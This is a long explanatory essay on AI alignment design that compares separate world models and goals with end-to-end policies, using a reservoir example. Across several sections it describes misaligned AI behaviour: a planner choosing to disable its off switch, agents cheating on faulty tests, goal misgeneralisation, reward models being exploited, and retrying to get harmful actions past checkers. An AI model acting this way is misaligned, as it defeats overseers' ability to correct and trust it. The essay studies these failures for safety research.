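Training the world model on a separate signal removes the most direct cause of dishonesty, which is reward for the effects of its answers. That cause remains if the world model is a separate module but is still trained on the same reward as the policy.

Training the reporter can reintroduce the influence of human approval. In the 2021 design, the predictor learns only to forecast readings, but the reporter learns from people's judgements, which gives rise to the evaluation simulator. Separation limits the damage if developers freeze the predictor while they train the reporter. The engineers' mistakes about icy nights could then distort what the system says about the water but not its forecasts, and a probe or a better reporter could still recover the water level. In an end-to-end policy, the same mistakes could change the system's beliefs as well as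 its answers.

A planner can exploit a flawed reporter just as it exploits a flawed world model. A schedule that causes a flood the reporter misses can store more water than a safe one, so a planner that maximizes stored water will tend to choose such a schedule. A town that only asked the reporter about schedules written by its own engineers would encounter the reporter's mistakes much less often.

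Separation also doesn't determine what the system's words refer to. A predictor with no stake in the outcome can forecast every instrument reading correctly and contain an accurate estimate of the water level, yet answer "how high is the water?" by describing what the gauge will show. To rule this out, developers need evidence about how the system connects its internal state to its words, especially in cases where the instruments and the engineers are both wrong.

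## Whether separation makes goals easier to specify

Even with honest answers about the water, the engineers must give the planner a goal. Separation should help, because people can read the planner's table of losses and change it without retraining anything, as in the embankment example. They can also define the goal in terms of the river instead of the gauge.

An end-to-end policy has no such table. Its designers choose a reward and train the policy to obtain it, but nobody can look up what goal the policy has learned.

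### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on many levels, always with the coin at the far right beside a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so there was no mistake in the reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the right-hand end, usually straight past the coin. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

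During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. Like DreamerV3, the agent had an actor and a critic, and the researchers found that this reward had trained the actor to go right but the critic to favour the wall at the end of a level. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

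More varied training helps the agent learn the intended goal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal through further training on levels with moved coins, without reward information on those levels.

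Designers can use such fixes only if they suspect that two things that occur together in training might not occur together later. If every dangerous night in the reservoir's records fell in spring, a policy trained on them might learn to open the gate in spring. Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training reward had been compatible with either choice, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

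A planner with the written goal "touch the coin" would go to the coin wherever it was, provided its world model represented coins. But many planners learn their reward function from experience, as DreamerV3 does. On the original CoinRun levels, "reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes at the wall" fit that experience equally well, so a planner could learn the wrong one and pursue it efficiently. A separate goal module therefore doesn't prevent misgeneralisation unless people write the goal or give the module better evidence.

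### Defining a flood

The engineers could define a flood as a gauge reading above 10 metres or as water above 10 metres. The definitions give the same result on ordinary nights, but different results if the controller opens the gate in the sharp bursts that block the gauge's pipe. Suppose the bursts let out so little water that the town avoids a shortage but floods if heavy rain comes. If the chance of heavy rain is 0.3, the expected losses are as follows.

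| Plan | Flood defined by the gauge | Flood defined by the water |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 30 | 30 |
| Release | 14 | 14 |
| Open in bursts | 0 | 30 |

The planner chooses the bursts under the gauge definition but releases the water properly under the water definition, even though its forecasts are the same in both cases.

A goal about the water level is easy to write if the world model is a program with a variable called `level`. If the model is a network whose embedding has 512 numbers, the water level may be some complicated function of all of them. The engineers have to find that function before they can use it in the goal, and a probe might find the gauge reading instead of the actual water level.

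John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is part of a more general difficulty. What people value is mostly a function of latent variables in their own picture of the world. They want strangers to be happy, for example, and don't merely want to receive evidence that strangers are happy. If $X$ stands for the things in a person's model and $u$ for how much the person values them, the person tries to choose actions that maximise

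$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)].$$

Both the expectation and $X$ belong to the person's model. An AI system that used this model would inherit its mistakes, but a more accurate model might contain nothing corresponding to $X$. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are, but no fact about the world could satisfy the wish. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables refer to, and how to turn them into an objective for an AI system.

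Asking people doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a low rank to worlds with mass graves in the news, but can't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The system could conclude that people prefer atrocities to stay out of the news. If it asked people to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the effects of those actions, including effects that don't fit their understanding of the world. Watching what people do is no better, because the system can't learn from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices can't affect.

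Some concepts are much easier to find in a world model than others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would recognise trees, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Water above a dam is probably just as recognisable. If the residents asked for "a healthy river", the engineers would have to choose among oxygen levels, temperature, fish and perhaps the look of the banks. Some residents might also believe that the river sickens whenever the old mill wheel stops. A separate world model gives the engineers a place to look for these concepts, but they still need to decide what the residents mean.

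### When the model changes under the goal

Finding the right variable once may not be enough if the world model keeps learning. Suppose the engineers find that the 37th number in the embedding tracks the water level and write the goal in terms of it. After retraining, the model might store the level somewhere else. The planner would then be minimising an arbitrary quantity until someone noticed.

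The harder case is when a better model no longer uses the old concept. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in 2011, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. The controller's first model might contain a single water level and a rule that the town floods above 10 metres. A later model might track water through streets, drains and cellars, and predict damage better without computing whether "the town" floods.

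De Blanc's proposal, worked out for models with finitely many states, was to translate the old goal. The agent looks for a translation between old and new states that preserves as well as possible how actions change them. If $\psi(s \mid s')$ is the weight that this translation gives to the old state $s$ when the new state is $s'$, the value of the new state is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \psi(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

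If only the cellars by the river fill up, the translation might match this state to the old "flood" with weight 0.6 and to "no flood" with weight 0.4. If the loss is 100 for a flood and 0 for no flood, the new state gets a loss of 60. But the translation depends on how the states respond to the gate, which has little to do with how much the residents mind wet cellars. The residents might put the loss at 5, or at 500 if people sleep in the cellars.

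The engineers could stop the model from learning, but it would then keep its mistakes. They could also require every new model to keep predicting the old variables, which works as long as someone can correctly label cases the old definition didn't anticipate. An end-to-end policy has the same problem, because further training can change its concepts and its goal together. With a separate goal, engineers can at least test after each update whether the variable named in the goal still tracks the water.

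### Searching for mistakes in the goal

A planner can exploit errors in its goal as well as errors in its world model. Suppose the world model is perfect and the goal is a network that classifies the streets in predicted photographs of the town as wet or dry. Residents labelled its training photographs, nearly all of which were taken by day. If the network classifies dark, wet streets as dry, the planner can get a perfect score by flooding the town at night, even though all its predictions are correct.

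The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose a harmful one that the evaluator has wrongly scored highly. Suppose the evaluator gives a perfect score to one harmful plan in a million, and no other plan gets a perfect score. A planner that compares 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one of these harmful plans. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is almost certain. Reducing the evaluator's error rate to one in a billion brings the risk at a million plans back to 0.1%, but a faster computer could raise it again by letting the planner compare more plans.

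A critic of this design would say that the problem goes beyond the evaluator's imperfections. The planner searches for plans that the evaluator rates highly, so dry streets are a means to a high rating. The engineers then have to protect the evaluator against a search they built themselves. Someone choosing a birthday present also judges each idea by imagining a friend's reaction, but they normally consider a few ideas and stop, rather than searching every possible object for the one that would produce the strongest imagined reaction. On this view, developers should train agents to value the outcome itself and to use their judgement to compare a few sensible plans.

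This would remove the search for flaws in the evaluator, but designers would still depend on training to produce the right values, which it failed to do in CoinRun. To choose between the designs, they need some idea of how often training gives an agent the wrong values and how often a planner exploits flaws in a good evaluator. The better choice may well depend on the agent's ability, because an evaluator that is adequate for a weak planner can fail with a strong one.

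### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun has made the most prominent case for giving AI systems explicit goals. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent with separate modules for perception, prediction, cost and action. The *intrinsic cost* module takes the current state, or one that the world model predicts, and computes a single number for the agent's immediate discomfort. Designers hard-wire this module so that learning can't change it. A trainable *critic* predicts future intrinsic costs, and an *actor* looks for the actions that keep costs lowest. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that because the cost is differentiable, the agent can compute how a small change in an action would affect the cost.

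In later slides, LeCun (2023) distinguished a *task objective*, which measures how far a state is from the goal, from *guardrail objectives*, fixed terms that are there for safety. A simplified version of the planner chooses actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$ to minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[C_{\text{task}}(z_t) + C_{\text{guard}}(z_t)\big] + V(z_H),$$

where $z_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps and $V$ is the critic's estimate of the costs after that. For the reservoir, the task might be to store water for the summer, with a guardrail against flooding the town.

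LeCun contrasts such systems with language models, whose developers add safety by fine-tuning. His systems would be "controllable and safe by design", he said in a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he calls them safe by construction and compares making them safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. He uses the same argument in reply to Bengio's proposal for AI without goals. In remarks quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he recommends the opposite and says that "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it".

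If the guardrail is a fixed function of the predicted river, a user can't talk the controller out of it. This is an advantage over language models, which people often talk out of their instructions. But LeCun's word "must" describes a constraint better than a sum of costs. The original controller holds the water when the chance of heavy rain is 10%, and it would still take that risk if the guardrail only added to the cost. A constraint that limits the risk to 1% would force it to release the water.

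Either version controls only what the cost function measures. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this his main objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests components of the intrinsic cost, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at the joy of nearby people, but gives no code for them. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give us strong reason to trust a highly capable agent.

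Some of the suggestions could make an agent harder to control. If low battery charge counts as hunger and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, the agent has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't help much, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Byrnes sketches how the kinder drives might be implemented. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on whether nearby humans are joyful, praising the robot or in pain, among other questions. The designers train a network to reproduce these scores, then freeze it as part of the intrinsic cost. An agent might then score highly by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, because they would be free of pain, delirious and grateful. It might also find video textures that fool the frozen network,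 and make its own videos to watch. Even if the network's scores were accurate, the critic could misjudge the cost of plans unlike those it was trained on. The CoinRun agent's critic failed in a similar way when it assigned value to a wall.

Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost creates a further difficulty, because its inputs come from a perception module that learns. Those inputs could change meaning while the function stays fixed, as in an ontological crisis. A cost function that took raw camera images as input would avoid this problem, but it would evaluate the images rather than the world. The 2022 paper also rules out outside modification of the intrinsic cost. This protects the agent from tampering, but engineers couldn't correct a mistake in its most basic goals, although they could still change its task.

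In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun names submission to humans and empathy as the essential guardrails, along with many simple rules such as not running people over. A robot could detect an imminent collision fairly reliably, but submission and empathy depend on what people want and feel, which makes them clear cases of the pointers problem. The Decoder reports that LeCun thinks a machine's morality will depend on how people define its goals and guardrails. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question.

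*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might address the problems Byrnes raised. Byrnes also has a plan for agents with learned world models, but says in *Plan for mediocre alignment* that he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) gives the company's first funding round as a reported $1 billion, and *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) gives it as $1.03 billion. AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes planning towards a desired state but does not describe guardrails.

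In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaky sandboxes. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. Better sandboxes would surely help, but if he is right about the agents, the incident also points to a risk in his own design. A system that must fulfil its goal will do so even when the people who wrote the goal left something out.

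The aircraft comparison is reasonable for a reservoir gate or a warehouse robot, where engineers can see a failure, fix the cost function and try again. Byrnes is writing about systems that can outplan their makers and might resist the repair, so he thinks developers should solve the problem before they build anything.

### Asking less of the written goal

Designers can make a system depend less on a perfect goal by setting limits and letting the planner do anything within them, as the formal safety specifications of Guaranteed Safe AI do. "Keep the flood risk below 1%" is easier to write than a full account of what a town's residents want. But the planner could still harm anything the limit doesn't cover.

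Another way is to restrict the search. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed agents called *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-rated fraction of plans that a trusted source might produce. Suppose one in 10,000 of a skilled operator's plans would happen to block the gauge's pipe. A planner that maximises the gauge-based score would pick such a plan whenever it found one. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one, because discarding 90% of the plans can make the blocking plans at most ten times as common. However, a quantilizer rarely does much better than the operator's best ordinary plans.

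An *assistance game* leaves the goal open. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI system share a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows, and the system learns about it from what the person does. The planner's formula becomes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid h, a)\,U_\theta(s'),$$

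so the goal is now one more latent variable that the system has beliefs about.

Each release of water from the reservoir has an even chance of killing the fish. Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 0.3 to the town counting dead fish as a loss of 60. At a 0.3 chance of rain, holding the water has an expected loss of 30. Releasing it has an expected loss of 14 if the fish don't matter and 44 if they do, which averages 23, so without more information the controller releases the water. If it can ask an engineer first, it will hold when the fish matter and release when they don't, for an average loss of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 14 = 18.8. By its own estimate, it gains 4.2 by asking and acting on the answer. A controller that was certain the fish didn't matter would expect to gain nothing by asking.

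Whether the controller follows the engineer's answer depends on how often it assumes the engineer is wrong. If it assumes an error rate above about 27%, it will release the water whatever the answer is. It also can't learn a goal that isn't among its hypotheses. If no $\theta$ includes fish, it may treat the engineer's protests as evidence of something else, or as mistakes.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in simple settings. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, which helps a person build structures in Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the person has. The system uses a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and a search like AlphaZero's to plan while uncertain about the goal. It did better than model-free reinforcement learning and imitation learning, and in a study with human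 players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish. This is good evidence that a planner can work with an uncertain goal on a much larger scale than before. But a Minecraft building is an unusually easy goal, because the assistant can see every block and the right answer is a definite arrangement of them.

All methods that learn goals from people need assumptions about how behaviour relates to values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations can't supply these assumptions, and AssistanceZero gets them from its model of human players. If the learned goal is a fixed reward model and a planner maximises its score, the planner can find plans that the model scores too highly, as it can with any other evaluator.

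### Values learned along with concepts

A language model may avoid several of these problems because it learns from people's descriptions of the world and of what they care about. If it is told to protect the town from floods, it is unlikely to treat a blocked gauge as success, since people don't write about floods that way. It may also have learned that residents would mind losing the fish, even if no one included fish in a loss table. Its designers never have to find the number that represents water. Wentworth exempts AI that purely imitates people from the pointers problem, although such an AI would share people's shortcomings.

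An end-to-end policy also has no explicit evaluator to search against when it acts. It can produce a sensible gate schedule directly, without comparing a million schedules to find the one with the highest score. In this respect it resembles the person choosing a present.

The argument is weaker for current agents than for pure imitators, because current agents are trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. This training searches for policies that score well with a checker or a reward model, and it can find policies that exploit the checker's mistakes. Because it makes many small updates to the weights, the result may be a lasting habit of cheating rather than one bad plan. The agents that copied a teammate's trick to pass a faulty test presumably had the human concept of cheating, but that wasn't enough to stop them.

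Learning concepts and values together also means that a narrow change can affect both. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples said the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The models had evidently learned something about the intention behind the code, which supports the idea that they absorb human concepts. But developers of an ordinary product could make such a change by accident, and no table of losses would show them that the goal had changed.

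Designers can try to combine the two approaches by using a language model to rate each predicted outcome a planner considers. The language model supplies the human concepts, and people can still read and edit its instructions. However, a planner that compares enough outcomes will tend to find the ones the language model rates incorrectly.

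## Putting the model and the decision-maker back together

A world model and a goal do nothing until some procedure acts on them. That procedure can be very short. If `predict` is any system that forecasts the results of an action, five lines turn it into an agent:

```
while True:
    actions = propose(history)
    losses = {a: expected_loss(predict(history, a)) for a in actions}
    best = min(actions, key=losses.get)
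    history += [best, execute(best)]
```

At the reservoir, `propose` lists holding and releasing. The next line runs the predictor on each action and computes an expected loss of 30 for holding and 14 for releasing. The program picks the action with the smaller loss, opens the gate, records what happens and starts again. The predictor needs no retraining, and it could be the same one the engineers queried an hour earlier. Li and colleagues find this pattern of proposing, simulating and scoring in several language agents.

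### Which safety properties carry over

If the predictor is honest and has no stake in the outcome, its forecasts stay honest inside the loop, because the loop only queries it. But its average accuracy becomes a worse guide to how things will go, because the loop, like any planner, can exploit the predictor's errors.

The model has no stake in what happens, but the combined program does. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineers will switch the controller off tonight for maintenance, which leaves the gate shut. The expected loss is 30 if they do and 14 if they don't, or 22 on average. If `propose` also lists "disable the off switch, then release", that plan has an expected loss of 14, so the program chooses it and the engineers can no longer switch the controller off. The loop and the loss table are enough to produce this behaviour, even though every forecast is honest.

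Engineers could catch this more easily than similar behavior in an end-to-end policy, because the plan appears in a list with its score beside it. They could delete the plan, or add a rule that rejects any action the predictor rates as likely to reduce their control.

Low risk is harder to preserve because the Scientist AI's guardrail limits how much one released answer can raise the log-odds of harm, but an agent may take hundreds of actions. If each action may add 0.05 and the increases add up, a hundred actions could add 5, which would raise a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed total among the actions, so a total of 0.5 would allow 0.005 for each of a hundred. Designers would first have to show how the effects of single actions combine, since filling the reservoir on Monday may be harmless unless the controller also holds the water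 on Wednesday.

### Bengio's case for an honest agent

The Scientist AI's safety theorem doesn't cover agents built on its Predictor, but in their July 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could be part of an agent without becoming an agent itself. The Predictor would still only forecast, and the audited scaffold would choose the actions, so the system's goals would be in the scaffold's ordinary code.

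In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Bengio compared the Predictor to a climate model, which gives the same answer even if people do something stupid with it. He said a guardrail is already slightly agentic because it decides whether to release an answer, but its only goal is to avoid harm. The next step would be to ask how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to build a policy from the answers.

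Bengio doesn't want to train that policy separately from the guardrail. A capable policy trained by reinforcement learning could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. He would instead train one network to answer both kinds of question, in a way that keeps the policy from optimising heavily where the harm estimates are uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, so the system could reject questions it can't answer well.

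This should make exploitation less likely, but it makes the check less independent. If the network has no information about the dam upstream, it may choose a dangerous gate schedule and then approve it. A separate guardrail trained on different records might catch the mistake. Bengio says the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantee extends to the agent. He had published no proof of this when Robert Wiblin recorded the interview in April 2026, and the July paper lists safety cases for agents as future work.

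### Three arrangements in language agents

Developers of language agents face a similar choice between shared and separate networks. A *text world model* takes a situation and a possible action and describes in text what would follow, such as the next web page or the output of a command. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways to connect one to an agent. A single language model can serve as both agent and world model, with a different prompt for each role. The two can also share a network but have separate *adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained for each role. Or the world model can be a separate network that any agent can query.

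| Arrangement | Where errors enter | What people can audit |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | A wrong belief affects forecasts and choices alike, and training for either role can damage the other | Any forecasts the model writes down |
| Shared network, separate adapters | Mistakes in the shared part affect both roles, and each adapter can add its own | Written forecasts, and the behaviour of each adapter when tested alone |
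| Separate text world model | The forecast may be wrong, or the agent may misread or ignore it | The world model's record against real outcomes, and every forecast it gave the agent |

A single model takes the least compute to run and needs no translation between its parts. However, if developers retrain it to act better, earlier tests of its forecasts may no longer apply.

Developers can freeze a separate world model, test it thoroughly and use it with many agents, but those tests don't measure the agent's own beliefs. Li and colleagues cite agents that consulted an available world model in fewer than 1% of episodes.

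Sharing weights may mix the two roles less than one would expect. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. In the first stage, they rewarded it for describing the next state in words close in meaning to what really happened. In the second, they rewarded it for finishing chores. They then compared how each stage had changed the network's weights. Each change is a set of matrices, and they factored each matrix as

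$$\Delta = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are the input patterns that the change responds to, and the columns of $U$ are the patterns it adds to the output.

The two stages responded to much the same inputs but produced nearly perpendicular outputs. When the researchers deleted the first stage's 500 main output directions from the second stage's change, the agent completed 91.7% of familiar tasks, up from 87.0%. When they kept only those directions, it completed 60.4%. Learning to act evidently relied very little on rewriting the outputs that learning to predict had used.

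That is encouraging for shared networks, though the evidence comes from two benchmarks and two fairly small models. Xu and colleagues also improved the agent by continuing to train its predictions during the second stage, so training for reward alone had probably not made full use of what the agent had learned about the game.

### What agents gain from a world model

In the same experiments, learning to predict helped mainly with unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained only for reward completed 84.6% of familiar tasks and 71.9% of unfamiliar ones. With world-model training first, they completed 87.0% and 81.8%. But when that first stage taught the model to reproduce the next state word for word, they completed only 66.4% and 55.2%, which was worse than with no world-model training.

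The most extensive results come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team trained text world models on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, search engines, phones and other software. In a test of how faithfully models predicted real responses, the team's 397-billion-parameter model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for the best outside model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Search results were the hardest to predict, with no model scoring above 38.

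The team then used world models to improve agents with 35 billion parameters in two ways. In some tests, a separate world model replaced real software while the agent practised by reinforcement learning. In others, the agent itself trained to predict what software would do, without practising actions.

| How the agent trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a separate simulator | Everyday digital tasks (Claw-Eval) | 65.4 | 69.7 |
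| With a separate simulator | Tool use across 32 applications (Tool Decathlon) | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| With a simulator told to create difficulties | Tool use across 32 applications (Tool Decathlon) | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| With a simulator told to create difficulties | Collecting facts from the web (WideSearch) | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| By learning to predict | Collecting facts from the web (WideSearch) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
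| By learning to predict | Work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| By learning to predict | Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| By learning to predict | Calling functions (BFCL v4) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The quality of the simulator mattered. An ordinary Qwen model in the same role raised the Claw-Eval score only to 66.7. On Tool Decathlon, practice helped only when the simulator had detailed instructions about the hidden state of the software and the difficulties to introduce, such as errors and incomplete results. For web research, the simulator generated fictional worlds and held back full answers, so the agent learned to open pages instead of relying on search summaries. An agent that practised in these fictional worlds scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for one that practised on a live search engine.

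Learning to predict also improved the forecasts that agents wrote in their reasoning. On terminal tasks, the share of correct forecasts rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. While setting up a mailing list, one trained agent correctly predicted that the mail server would reject the address before reaching the setting the agent had planned to change, so it changed a different one. This supports the team's explanation that better forecasts led to better actions. But the comparison agents had no extra training, so the tests can't show how much another form of reinforcement learning would have helped.

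These world models were used only during training, so an overseer of the finished agents has only the agents' own reasoning to read. Evidence about using a world model at decision time is more scattered. Li and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter world model raised success on a set of Android tasks by 7.4%.

### What a separate model costs

Looking ahead takes computation. If an agent compares five actions and simulates each three steps ahead, it needs 15 forecasts before it acts. Sometimes looking ahead still saves time. Li and colleagues describe a system for machine-learning tasks in which each training run takes hours. The system predicts which of two solutions will do better and runs only that one.

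The world model's predictions must also contain the details the decision-maker needs. A river model might predict that the water will be "high" when the decision depends on whether it will pass 10 metres. Ordinary measures of accuracy can miss this problem. In a simulated online shop, a predicted page can match the real page almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for. Researchers have therefore begun to reward world models for predictions that lead an agent to the same action as the real result would.

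Small errors add up over long plans. Specially trained models can predict single steps in simple text games with about 99% accuracy. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy will get 20 steps in a row right 82% of the time. With 95% accuracy per step, that falls to 36%.

### How reliable a world model is as a checker

Developers can also use a world model only to check the actions an agent proposes, which is an informal version of the gatekeeper in Guaranteed Safe AI. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A checker that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones will stop 9 of the 10, along with about 50 harmless actions. About 85% of the actions it blocks will be harmless, so people may get used to overruling it.

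One web agent in the survey by Li and colleagues sends rejected actions back with the checker's reasons and tries again, which worked better than only ranking the first set of candidates. But retrying can weaken a safety check. If each harmful proposal has an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent that makes ten such proposals has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

Text world models are also unreliable at predicting some of the things that matter most to a safety checker. Li and colleagues cite evidence that language models often miss side effects that spread through an organisation. They also describe a study that compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found many of the simulated users too polite and forgiving. A checker with the same bias might expect residents to take a false flood alarm calmly. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets*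 that attackers can make text world models used as checkers mispredict the results of actions. A reservoir controller with such a checker would still need ordinary protections, such as a mechanical limit on how far the gate can open.

### Whether assembled systems can compete

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect systems that act on their own to beat systems that only advise. People are slow, so anyone who waits for a person to approve each step will lose business to someone who doesn't. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can learn which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. A reservoir agent could open the gate slightly on a dry night to learn how fast the channel drains, which the archives might not show.

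Bengio's answer to the second reason is that a good predictor can help choose experiments. If $T$ is an unknown fact and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, the expected information from an experiment $a$ with result $o$ is

$$H(T \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(T \mid h, a, o)\big].$$

An inspection that settles whether a dam is weak provides, on average, about 0.69 bits of information if the dam has an 18.5% chance of being weak, and about 0.08 bits if the chance is 1%. The five-line program could use this score to choose inspections, with a guardrail to reject harmful experiments.

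This shows how a system could gather data without giving its predictor a stake in the result. But it also means that much of Gwern's argument holds, since the useful system is now an agent. Another difficulty, raised by Wiblin, is that language models had a great deal of knowledge before they could reliably use a web page, and needed much more training to learn how. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn practical skills from records of any agent's actions, which is plausible but untested.

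The 2026 experiments support Gwern in one respect. When learning to predict improved an agent, developers didn't have to run a separate world model to get the benefit. The Qwen Team also cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who roughly doubled an agent's performance on terminal tasks by training it to predict terminal output while it learned to act. Competition therefore gives developers a good reason to train agents to predict, but much less reason to keep the predictor separate afterwards.

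Cost is another obstacle for the Scientist AI. Bengio says the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, and that an agentic version would need about as much computation as the leading models, an amount LawZero can't afford. Wiblin reports that critics worry the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

A company could keep its best end-to-end agent and still use a separate predictor to check its actions. Bengio agrees that this would roughly double the computation if the predictor had to be as capable as the agent. He thinks the predictor could need less because it would specialise in predicting harm, but he warns that a clever agent might defeat a weaker predictor. He sees this use as a way to gain time, not a full solution.

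Even a weaker check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent's own review misses 10% of harmful actions and a separate predictor misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 3% of harmful actions get past both. If the predictor misses everything the agent misses, 10% still get through. For models trained on mostly the same text, the figure is probably somewhere between 3% and 10%, which is a reason to give the predictor different training as well as different weights.

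The amount of computation also depends on how often the system needs checking. A reservoir controller makes one decision an evening and can easily run 15 forecasts for it. A software agent that takes 500 actions would need 7,500 forecasts, which could make it too slow to sell. If only ten of those actions are hard to undo, checking just those would take 150. Someone would still have to decide which ten they are, and an action's consequences aren't always obvious before the world model has predicted them.
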